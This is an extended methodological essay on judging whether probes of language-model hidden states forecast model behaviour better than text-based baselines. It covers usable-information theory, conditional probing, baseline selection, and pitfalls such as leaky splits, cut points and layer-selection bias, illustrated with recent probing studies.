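The most important reason activations and input text can differ in predictive value is that real predictors have limited computing power and data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, but it is almost useless to any realistic reader.

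Their solution is to restrict the predictor. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of predictors, such as all logistic classifiers or all neural networks of a certain design. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that a member of the class can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$, having read $X$, gives to what actually happens. The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

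$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Xu and colleagues require that the class always allow a predictor to ignore its input, so extra input never makes prediction worse. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller classes, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. For example, decrypting the message is a computation on $X$ that lets a limited reader predict more.

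Researchers describe this result differently but don't really disagree, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity that doesn't obey it. Xu and colleagues write that computation creates usable information and that this violates the inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, write that computing a feature doesn't violate the inequality, because it only makes existing information more usable.

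#### An example with two bits

Let the input be two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the target be their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Without any input, the best forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit.

A logistic classifier computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and turns it into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. To predict the target, it must give high scores to (0,1) and (1,0) and low scores to (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores for (0,1) and (1,0) add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the scores for (0,0) and (1,1). The average score is therefore the same for both values of the target, whatever the weights. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around that average can only increase the average loss. The classifier does best by giving every input a score of 0, which means a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 1 bit, so the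 usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now suppose that a network takes the two bits as input and one of its activations is their XOR, $a = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. A logistic classifier that uses $a$ can give a score of 10 when $a = 1$ and −10 when $a = 0$. Its loss is then below 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the activation gives this classifier 1 bit of usable information. A classifier that can also use the product $x_1x_2$ can compute the XOR from the input bits, so it gets 1 bit from either the input or the activation.

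| Class of predictors | Usable information from the two input bits | Usable information from the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Logistic classifier with a product term | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The activation is a function of the input, and the input contains all the information needed for the answer. The logistic classifier does better with the activation only because the network has already done a step that the classifier can't do.

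#### How large can the difference be?

Two bits and one product are a toy case, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference can persist even when the predictor is a language model. The paper uses cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. The starting row determines every later row, so it contains complete Shannon information about them.

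Finzi and colleagues trained language models to read a random starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power. Under rule 30, they made no progress.

However, in a separate experiment with only eight steps of rule 30, a transformer reached the theoretical optimum. A predictor given the row at step 40 would have eight steps left to compute instead of 48, so it could probably predict a final row that looks random to a predictor given only the starting row. Finzi and colleagues did not run this comparison. The row at step 40 is analogous to a model's activations because it is an intermediate state in a computation that the starting row fully determines.

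Pseudorandom generators, used in cryptography, are an even more extreme case. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. If such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can predict the next digit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance, but anyone with the seed can compute every digit.

A text predictor has an easier task with a language model than in either example. The model's later computation isn't designed to be unpredictable, and nothing is secret, since anyone with the text and the weights can run the model. Activations therefore have an advantage only over predictors that can't reproduce the relevant part of the model's computation. Such predictors may lack the computing power, the weights, or enough data to learn a good substitute.

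#### Limited data

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a class, but a researcher has only the one that training found. A large text-reading network may be able to forecast a model's errors, but 5,000 labelled examples may be too few to train it to do so. A linear probe on the activations has much less to learn, so it could predict the errors better even if the text reader's class contains a better predictor. The probe's advantage would be useful in practice, but it might disappear with 5 million examples.

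Xu and colleagues give a bound on how far an estimate of usable information can be from the true value. It is the sum of a term that grows with the richness of the class and the term

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $B$ limits the size of the log probabilities, and the bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. With 10,000 examples, $B = 5$ and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.27 in natural-log units, or 0.39 bits. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual errors are usually much smaller. But it can't certify a gain of a few hundredths of a bit. Zhang and colleagues observe that an estimate can come out slightly above or below zero when the true value is exactly zero. In their tests, they treat anything up to 0.01 bits as nothing.

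### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "baselined probing" for training one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, then subtracting the scores. They show that this method can miss information that the activations add to the baseline.

Suppose the target consists of two independent fair bits: whether the model's answer will be long or short, and whether it will be right or wrong. The prompt asks for a long or a short answer, so the baseline can predict only the length. The activations might also predict only the length, or they might predict only the correctness. Either way, each source gives 1 of the 2 bits and the scores tie, but the activations add information to the baseline only in the second case, where they supply the missing bit.

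Conditional probing separates the two situations. One probe receives the baseline $B$ with zeros in place of the activations, and the other receives the baseline and the activations together. The gain over the baseline is the first probe's loss minus the second's:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, A)$$

| The baseline reveals | The activations reveal | Baseline alone | Activations alone | Difference in scores | Both together | Gain over the baseline |
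|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Length | Correctness | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

In theory, the difference in scores can understate how much the activations add to the baseline, but can't overstate it. A probe with both inputs could ignore the baseline, so it does at least as well as a probe on the activations alone. Activations that beat the baseline on their own must therefore add something to it. Activations that tie or lose may still add a good deal, but testing this requires a probe with both inputs.

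Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. They used linear probes followed by a softmax to predict each word's part of speech, with the word's own embedding as the baseline. By the difference in scores, the first layer had 0.20 bits more than the baseline and the second had 0.16. The gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent drop from the first layer to the second was therefore in information the embedding already provided, and the second layer kept most of what the context added.

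One of the ten comparisons breaks the theoretical rule. For predicting whether a sentence is positive or negative, the first layer's difference in scores is 0.18 bits and its gain is 0.17 bits. The discrepancy must come from estimation or rounding, and it gives a rough idea of how precise such figures are.

The same method can test whether a simple feature of a text contains all of the text's usable information. Zhang and colleagues examined a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The full tweets gave a small language model 0.649 bits about the label, and a list of offensive words gave it 0.563 bits. Adding the full tweet to the list provided between 0.01 and 0.1 more bits. Almost all the usable information in the tweets was therefore in the offensive words.

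### Every result is relative to a class of predictors

The size of the gain also depends on which predictors the researcher allows. In the XOR example, suppose the baseline is the two input bits and the activation is their XOR. Adding the activation to the baseline gains 1 bit with logistic classifiers, but nothing with classifiers that can use a product term. Allowing richer classifiers can also increase the gain. If the baseline holds one of the two input bits and the activations hold the other, combining them gains nothing with logistic classifiers but 1 bit with the richer ones.

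Researchers disagree about which class of probe to use. According to Hewitt and colleagues, some argue for simple probes and others for complex ones. They report that one group concluded from the data-processing inequality that probing can't tell us anything meaningful, because a sentence always contains at least as much information as its representation. Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality but reply that probing was never meant to measure Shannon information. They regard the choice of class as a hypothesis about the form in which a network holds information. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is available to anything that can compute a linear map, including the model's next layer.

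This reply convincingly defends the readability claim, which is about what a simple probe can extract. It doesn't justify the broader claim that activations predict the future better than the text does, because that isn't true for all predictors. A well-formed result would be, for example, that activations add 0.2 bits of predictive information beyond prompt length and word counts for linear predictors trained on 10,000 examples. Another researcher using a stronger text reader could find no gain on the same model and questions, and both results would be correct.

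## Which baselines should activations have to beat?

When a probe clearly beats a baseline, the information that the baseline uses can't by itself explain the probe's score. Beating a baseline therefore rules out a particular rival explanation, though beating a weak one rules out very little. The table lists common baselines roughly in order of how much information they can extract from the text.

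| Baseline | What it uses | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each outcome is | One outcome is so common that always guessing it scores well |
| Word frequencies and bigrams | Single words and adjacent pairs | Certain words or phrases go with the outcome |
| Length and other metadata | Length, date, topic, source | Long questions, or those from one source, fail more often |
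| TF-IDF classifier | All the words, weighted by rarity | Distinctive vocabulary goes with the outcome |
| Sentence embedding | A vector from a separate network that summarises the text | General topic and meaning predict the outcome |
| Hand-built question features | Whatever the researcher suspects matters | Known signs of difficulty predict the outcome |
| Fine-tuned text reader | The full text in order, through a network trained on the target | A network of that size can learn the forecast from the text |
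| Large model judging the text | The full text and broad knowledge | A capable reader could infer the outcome |

Baselines further down the table don't always score higher, because scores also depend on the target and the number of labelled examples.

When the target is a later word, the majority-class baseline always guesses the most frequent word. A bigram model guesses the word that most often follows the current one. Predicting "York" from the hidden state at "New" is therefore very weak evidence that activations predict better than text, since a bigram model would probably guess it too.

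### Word counts and question features

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how far a probe's lead can shrink as the baselines improve. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions and sorted its responses into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

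A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so the model usually gets questions about later events wrong. If a researcher mixes these questions with easy ones about older facts, a probe can predict correctness just by detecting which group a question belongs to. The text also reveals the group, because most of the later questions mention a year. In Kazei's data, simple text features identified the group with 95.2% accuracy.

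To address this, Kazei added 153 obscure questions about facts from before the cutoff. The model answered 33.3% of these correctly, compared with 62.2% of the well-known older questions and 19.5% of the later ones. A probe tested only on older questions can't succeed by detecting whether a question is about facts from before or after the cutoff.

One of Kazei's baselines is a TF-IDF classifier. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and in its basic form it gives term $t$ in text $d$ the weight

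$$w_{t,d} = \text{tf}_{t,d} \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}_t}$$

where $\text{tf}_{t,d}$ is how often the term occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\text{df}_t$ is how many of them contain the term. With 784 questions, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of ln 1 = 0. A word that occurs in only eight has a weight of ln 98, or about 4.6, for each occurrence. A logistic classifier then learns which terms go with which outcome. Kazei's version uses single words and adjacent pairs, and drops any term that occurs in only one question.

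Another baseline uses eight hand-built features: the question's length in characters and in words, whether it mentions a year, which year, whether it ends with a question mark, and how many capitalised words, digits and commas it has. A third baseline adds the subject area. A fourth also adds the category that the question's author assigned (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff). This category is a human estimate of difficulty, so it includes knowledge that isn't explicit in the text.

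| Target | Majority class | TF-IDF | Strongest of the four baselines | Probe | Probe's lead over the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Correct or not, older questions only | 52.7% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 66.7% | 75.2% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
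| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On the older questions, the probe beats the majority class by 32.1 points but the strongest text baseline by only 3.0. On the obscure questions, the eight hand-built features beat the probe by 2.5 points, though with 153 questions that difference is well within the noise. The text baselines remove most of the evidence that the model's activations contain a good deal of information about whether its answer will be right, a conclusion that the majority-class comparison alone would have supported.

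The result also depends on the model. Kazei ran the same comparison on PopQA and TriviaQA, two larger collections of factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's lead in predicting correctness was 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 4.4 and 9.6 points. Llama refuses more often, but leaving out refusals reduced the probe's lead only to 20.8 and 17.7 points.

These leads are large, but the baselines may be too weak for these questions. PopQA's questions cover people, places and works that range from famous to obscure, and a model is more likely to answer correctly about the famous ones. A classifier that drops every name occurring in only one question can't learn which of those names are famous. A text reader with broad knowledge might recognize them, and its forecasts could then be much closer in accuracy to the probe's. Kazei acknowledges that the baselines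 are probably a lower bound on what a text classifier could achieve.

### A probe can win by reading better

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model abandons its earlier position because the user objects. The probes used activations from the end of the finished response, so they detected the behavior after it occurred rather than predicting it. A TF-IDF classifier scored nearly as well. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on opinions, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 and TF-IDF's was 0.84. For Gemma-3-12B-IT on factual claims, the scores were 0.98 and 0.97.

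Baez and colleagues found that Llama's activations beat TF-IDF, which shows only that the activations contain something that weighted word counts miss. TF-IDF discards most of the word order and treats words with the same meaning as unrelated, so beating it doesn't establish their conclusion that the activations contain some information beyond what is in the text.

A stronger text baseline uses a sentence embedding, a single vector that a separate pretrained network computes for a whole text. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on four open models with three text classifiers. The bag-of-words classifier used TF-IDF on words and word pairs, the n-gram classifier added runs of three to five characters, and the third classifier used embeddings from the E5 network. All of them were trained on the same 1,600 user requests.

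The task was to classify each request by three yes-or-no properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. Guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. On a main test of 920 requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94.0%, compared with 83.3% for the bag-of-words baseline, 86.0% for n-grams and 84.1% for E5.

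Choo and colleagues then tested 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory search, but the answer is in the request. The probes' accuracy fell to 60.5%, and the three baselines' accuracy fell to between 35.9% and 38.6%.

None of this tests whether activations predict later computation, because the three properties belong to the request and anyone who reads it carefully can determine them. A capable text reader would score close to 100% on the misleading requests almost by construction, because the researchers had another language model label the candidates without seeing the proposed labels and kept only those that passed its checks.

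The study still helps in choosing baselines. Its probes led by 8 to 11 points on the main test and by more than 20 on the misleading requests, even though the task involved no forecasting. They led because the probed model captured the text's meaning better. A forecasting probe could beat TF-IDF or E5 for the same reason, without using any information specific to what the model will do next. To rule this out, the baseline must capture the text's meaning about as well as the probed model does.

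A fine-tuned text reader can do this. It is a pretrained language model trained further to predict the target from the text. It can use word order, meaning and some knowledge of the world, and during training it also learns how the probed model tends to behave. Neither Kazei nor Choo and colleagues trained one, so we can't tell from their results how much of the probes' lead would remain against one.

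### Why a capable judge can fail

Another option is to ask a large language model for the forecast without training it for the task. This can fail badly, as it did in *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), which studied how irrelevant details affect a model's answers to physics problems.

The researchers built families of four prompts that differ in one detail that doesn't affect the correct answer. In one family, the model must calculate an object's kinetic energy, and the prompts give the laboratory's floor area as 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. They measured how much probability Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer in each version. They called a family "sensitive" if the log probability fell by at least 0.5 from the first version to any other, meaning the probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more.

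To predict whether a family was sensitive, the probe used the hidden state after layer 18 at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions. Mishra and colleagues tested it and many other predictors on 135 families, 70 of which were sensitive.

| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correctness | Hidden states | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | Hidden states | 0.760 |
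| Fitted entropy | Next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Nine combined features | Prompt statistics and output probabilities | 0.705 |
| Comparison of two versions | The model's outputs | 0.668 |
| TF-IDF | The prompt | 0.651 |
| TF-IDF | The generated answer and its rationale | 0.646 |
| Classifier on the chain of thought | Generated text | 0.599 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Several outputs | 0.537 |
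| Language model as judge | No labelled examples | 0.480 |

The judge scored slightly below chance, probably because sensitivity depends heavily on the model. Of 140 families, Qwen was sensitive on 70 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32, with 25 in common. We would expect 16 in common if the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, so the problem itself matters, but most of Qwen's sensitive families were not sensitive for Llama. The judge had no examples of Qwen's behaviour, so it had little evidence about which families Qwen would be sensitive on. TF-IDF is a much simpler method, but it did better because it learned from labelled examples.

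Outperforming an untrained judge is therefore weak evidence that a probe's activations predict better than text. The judge is a strong baseline when the target can be worked out from the text, such as whether an answer is true. When the target is a quirk of one model, a baseline that reads only text needs examples of that model's behaviour to predict it.

### Output-level signals

The model's next-token probabilities are neither input nor hidden states. The simplest signal to take from them is the probability of the top token. Another is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

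$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)$$

For the earlier example with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the entropy is 1.21. It would be 0 if the model were certain and 1.39 if all four words were equally likely.

Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sensitivity from the entropy of the next token. Their probe leads TF-IDF by 0.11, a difference they consider large enough to detect with 135 families. It leads the fitted entropy baseline by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data are compatible with either one being better.

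Results on other measures are mixed. The probe's probabilities had a slightly lower mean squared error than entropy's (0.204, compared with 0.214). But when the researchers set each predictor's threshold to flag 10% of the stable families, the probe missed more of the sensitive families (71.4%) than entropy did (64.3%).

Adding hidden states to the nine combined features raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. Conditional probing measures this kind of gain over a baseline, and the interval for the gain here runs from −0.001 to 0.137. However, the nine features score below entropy alone even though they include it, probably because 135 families are too few to fit them well. The predictor that uses both hidden states and the nine features beats fitted entropy by only 0.045.

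A tie between the probe and entropy suggests that much of what the probe found also shows up in the output probabilities. It doesn't show that the text predicts as well as activations do, because the model computes entropy from its last hidden state. Comparing activations with text baselines tests whether they predict better than the text. The comparison with entropy is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for access to hidden states.

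Kazei's refusal result shows why both are needed. The probe kept its 7.4-point lead over every text baseline, but the ten tokens most strongly associated with its direction are all forms of "as". The model's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe largely detects the word the model is about to write.

Kazei's other figures suggest that the next-token probabilities would have been enough to tell refusals from wrong answers. In a sample of 60 questions about events after the cutoff, all 30 refusals began with a word from a short list of openings, as did 3 of the 30 wrong answers. A rule that checks whether the most probable first token is on the list would classify 57 of the 60 correctly, or 95%, compared with the probe's 87.0% on the full set of 393 such questions. The comparison favors the rule, because Kazei drew up the list after seeing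 how the refusals begin. Even so, the probe's success is probably close to the trivial case of reading off the next word.

Output-level signals can also be weak. In Kazei's data, the typical probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Computing these averages requires the finished answer, so they aren't available for a forecast made at the end of the prompt.

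### Controls on the probe

A text baseline tests whether the text could explain a probe's score. Other controls test whether the probe itself or the experimental design could explain it.

One control is to shuffle the labels randomly across examples and retrain the probe. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the examples and their labels, so the probe should score near chance on new examples. Kazei's shuffled runs showed that a lead of about one point over the baselines can arise by chance.

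This is partly because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines. Suppose that all the predictors are equally good and that each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 29 scores will then be about 4.1 points too high and the best of four about 2.1, so the probe will lead by about two points through luck alone. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar scores. Choosing the layer on separate validation data, as Choo and colleagues did, removes this bias.

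Mishra and colleagues used shuffled labels when they tested the probe on areas of physics that weren't in its training data. The probe's AUROC was 0.750, but the average with shuffled labels was 0.734. Random labels should give about 0.5, so the shuffling may have preserved much of what the probe relied on. The researchers accept that the test doesn't establish that the probe works in unfamiliar areas.

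In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check, the control task. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity suggests that the probe could have reached its accuracy on the real task by memorising.

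Shuffling the labels can't reveal this kind of memorising, because it destroys the link between a word and its label. Researchers could run a control task for forecasting by giving each question template a random label. Kazei's questions come from 21 source files of up to 100 each, and near-duplicates can occur in both the training and the test data. Kazei notes that this helps the text baselines at least as much. In the physics study, 71% of test families belong to a group of similar templates that also occurs in training. Mishra and colleagues found that their probe identifies the type of template well but is poor at detecting whether the irrelevant number is close to the answer, which is when the largest effects occur.

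An untrained network controls for the architecture. Even random weights mix the input into many new numbers, and a probe may be able to use some of them. If a probe does equally well on an untrained copy of the model, training did not produce the information the probe relies on. Riechers and colleagues used this control with their small networks.

In a related check, Lee and Kondor (2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*) trained probes for toxicity and four other properties on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and transferred them to other networks without new labels. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.97 on Mistral-7B but between 0.51 and 0.63 on a randomly initialised network, which shows that the transfer depends on training. Lee and Kondor did not train a probe on the random network itself, so the result doesn't show how well such a probe could do.

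A simpler version of the same idea is to compare the layers with the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. In the physics study, a probe on Qwen's embeddings scored only 0.567, but for Llama the embedding layer scored higher than any later layer, at 0.702. Mishra and colleagues took this to mean that the Llama probe was relying on vocabulary, and made no claim about predicting Llama's behaviour from its hidden states.

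### What makes a comparison fair

The probe and the baseline should learn from the same labelled examples. Choo and colleagues did this for their text classifiers but not when they asked each model to classify the requests in words. Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right for 68.0% of requests, compared with 94.0% for the probes. But the prompt contained four examples and the probes learned from 1,600, so some of the difference may be because the model had not learned the researchers' boundaries between categories.

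Even with equal labels, a probe on activations and a text baseline may draw on very different amounts of training text. The activations come from a network pretrained on an enormous amount of text, while a TF-IDF classifier uses only the words in its training examples. Sentence embeddings and fine-tuned text readers reduce this difference because they also come from pretrained networks.

The baseline should also get as much tuning as the probe. If a researcher tries 29 layers and several settings for the probe, they should run a similar search for the baseline. This is easy to neglect, since the probe is usually the part the researcher hopes will work.

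Finally, the probe and the text baseline must get the same tokens. Baez and colleagues took activations at the end of the conversation, which reflect the user's claim, the model's first reply, the user's objection and the final response. Their TF-IDF classifier used only the final response. Some of the probe's lead could therefore come from the earlier turns, and a classifier given the full conversation might match the probe. In the physics study, the main probe averages hidden states over four versions of a problem, so it requires running the model four times. With a single version, a separately tuned probe scored 0.747.

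### May the baseline be larger than the model?

A text reader could have far more parameters than the model whose activations the probe uses. Whether it is still a fair baseline depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

There are good reasons to allow a larger text predictor as a baseline. The claim that activations predict better than the text does covers all text predictors, so it is wrong if a larger one forecasts equally well. An operator who wants warning of failures also has no reason to exclude a predictor because of its size. Although the probe is small, it depends on all the computation the probed model has already done, so comparing a linear probe on a seven-billion-parameter model with a linear classifier on word counts gives the probe a large hidden advantage.

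The objection to an unlimited text baseline is that, by the data-processing inequality, it can't predict worse than the activations do, so the test can have only one result. Compute matters too, because a probe adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model, while a larger text reader might need more than the model it monitors.

A larger model that reads the input text might also predict better for a reason mostly unrelated to the smaller model's computation. If it detects that a question is obscure, it can forecast that the smaller model will fail. This counts against the claim that only the activations reveal the coming error, but the smaller model may still have an internal estimate of its own success, because two predictors can reach the same forecast in different ways.

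The most informative single baseline is probably a text-only model of about the same size as the probed model, fine-tuned on the same examples as the probe. Both sides then use a similar amount of computation to process the text, so the probe can't win merely because the probed model is better at processing text. A larger text-only model is a useful addition if the paper reports its size and compute. If the probe loses only to the larger model, the activations still provide the forecast with little extra compute, but a trained network can also make it from the text.

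## How is a fair test carried out, step by step?

The result of a test also depends on where the researcher cuts the text, how they split the data and when they decide on the analysis. Kirin's study of a model called Ouro-RLTT is a useful example of these steps because it reports several mistakes in its earlier versions and how they affected the results. It is a single-author preprint, and the figures here come from its November 2026 version. Kirin has published the code and run records, but the model's weights aren't public, so other researchers can't repeat the whole study.

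Ouro-RLTT is a looped model. It runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times on every token, feeding the last layer's output back into the first, so each layer produces four hidden states at every position.

### Fix the target

Kirin's target is whether the model's final answer will be correct. The main test uses Horizon Logic, a collection of computer-generated logic questions. One question states that the engine doesn't start and that it isn't raining. It also gives two rules. If the engine starts, it is raining, and if the valve isn't closed, it is raining. The model must decide whether the statement "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown. It is true, because an open valve would mean rain, and it isn't raining. Generated questions suit this test because a program can check every answer. Their difficulty can also be roughly measured by proof depth, the number of rule applications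 a question requires (from 2 to 4).

The model answered each question four times with sampling, using up to 448 tokens per answer. It was told to end with a line giving the letter of its choice, but it often keeps writing after it has answered and may then give a different answer. Kirin took the label from the last answer in the text for the first set of questions and from the first answer for the second set. Using the first answer for the first set as well changes 77 of 1,745 labels, which is a lot when only about 12% of the answers are wrong.

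Kirin left out the 23% to 30% of sampled answers that never gave a readable choice, usually because they ran out of tokens. The test therefore covers only answers that ended in a readable choice. Someone monitoring the model halfway through an answer wouldn't know whether it would end in one.

The probe uses the hidden states after layers 24, 36 and 47 on all four loops, averaged over the token positions read. That makes 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 24,576 numbers per answer. Kirin puts them on a common scale and compresses them with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces them with a few combinations that capture most of their variation. A logistic classifier then predicts whether the answer will be correct.

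### Cut the text before the answer

The cut point is the last token position that the probe and the baseline may use. Earlier versions of the study put it at the final-answer line. With that cut point, the probe's AUROC on 680 logic questions was 0.763, compared with 0.652 for surface features such as text length and the model's confidence in its tokens. Kirin described this as a strictly pre-answer result.

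A later audit showed that it was not. Of 1,557 readable answers, 871 (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut. In the valve question, for example, the model writes that the statement is true and only then starts its final-answer line. A probe on that text could succeed by checking an answer that is already there rather than forecasting one. In other answers, the model wrote an empty final-answer line before it began to reason, so the cut removed all the reasoning.

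The same question arises with any probe placed late in a text. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied whether Qwen3-8B decides to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Before the model began its chain of thought, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, close to the 0.631 of a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation. The probe stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at three later points, up to three quarters of the way through the chain of thought, and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may simply recover what the model has just written. Their text baseline didn't include the reasoning, so it isn't a fair comparison for the 0.976.

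#### Keep the label out of the cut

Kirin's older cut had a subtler fault on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each solution was cut at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, to keep that number out of the text. If the correct answer is 42, a correct solution would end where it first reaches 42, while a wrong solution that never mentions 42 would continue to its answer line. The position of the cut therefore depends on whether the solution is correct, and a predictor could use the length of the remaining text without detecting anything about the reasoning. Three length features alone had an AUROC of 0.687 in that test, and part of this may be an artefact of the cut.

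The GSM8K labels also partly reflected the token limit, because many of the answers marked wrong were unfinished. With at most 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. When Kirin allowed 448 tokens on 600 other problems, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct.

#### A fixed number of tokens

For the new tests, Kirin read the prompt and the same number of generated tokens from every answer, so length could no longer indicate the label. A program flagged answers that already contained a conclusion, for example a letter after the final-answer marker or a phrase such as "the answer is C". The cutoff was set at 48 tokens, the longest at which at least 75% of the training answers contained no conclusion yet. Choosing the cutoff this way doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

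Kirin then removed the flagged answers and read 20 training texts by hand, none of which stated an answer. But the program had missed 15 answers that gave the choice after a bold "Final Answer" heading within the 48 tokens, so a short manual check isn't enough to prove that no stated answers remain. Leaving out those 15 answers barely changed the main result.

### Split by question

The model answers each question four times, and the four answers have much in common. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a probe can learn to identify the question and predict from how often the model got it right. A grouped split prevents this by putting all the answers to a question in the same set. Kirin uses grouped splits throughout and checks them in code, because an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results after rows built from the same source item ended up in both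 sets.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured the effect of this kind of leak. They used 144,000 written solutions to 35,854 maths problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When they split the data by solution instead of by problem, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with the training data. The AUROC for predicting correctness rose only slightly, from 0.814 to 0.817 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.817 for the larger one.

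A leak that has little effect on the headline score can still affect other results much more, as it did in a finer comparison on the smaller model. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether the probe was more likely to miss a failure when a single step had ruined the solution than when the solution had stayed recoverable to the end. After controls for length, difficulty and two other variables, the difference in miss rates was 0.037 when they split the data by problem and 0.085 when they split it by solution. They had decided in advance to count only differences above 0.08, so the leak in the split by solution would have reversed their conclusion.

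### Choose layers and settings on the training data

Picking the layer by its test score, as Kazei did, tends to inflate the result. One solution is to fix the choice of layer before testing. Kirin used three layers taken from earlier work on the same model, and *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used the layer at 70% of each model's depth. A fixed layer may not be the best one, so this approach can understate what the activations contain.

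Nested cross-validation allows a search without this bias. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, runs the entire search on the rest, and tests the winning layer once on the part set aside. They repeat the process with a different part set aside and average the scores. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this with 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. The search chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Several layers were about equally good, so the exact layer chosen means little.

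The size of the bias varies. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), reporting the best layer raised accuracy by between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies networks trained on recordings of brain activity, reports a larger effect of 0.034 on average and 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on the test data made a middle layer look better than the network's output when it was actually worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found almost no bias. Its AUROC for Qwen2-7B was 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 with nested cross-validation, and for GPT-2-Large the nested score was higher.

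Even a bias of one or two points matters when a probe's lead is as small as it was for correctness in Kazei's data.

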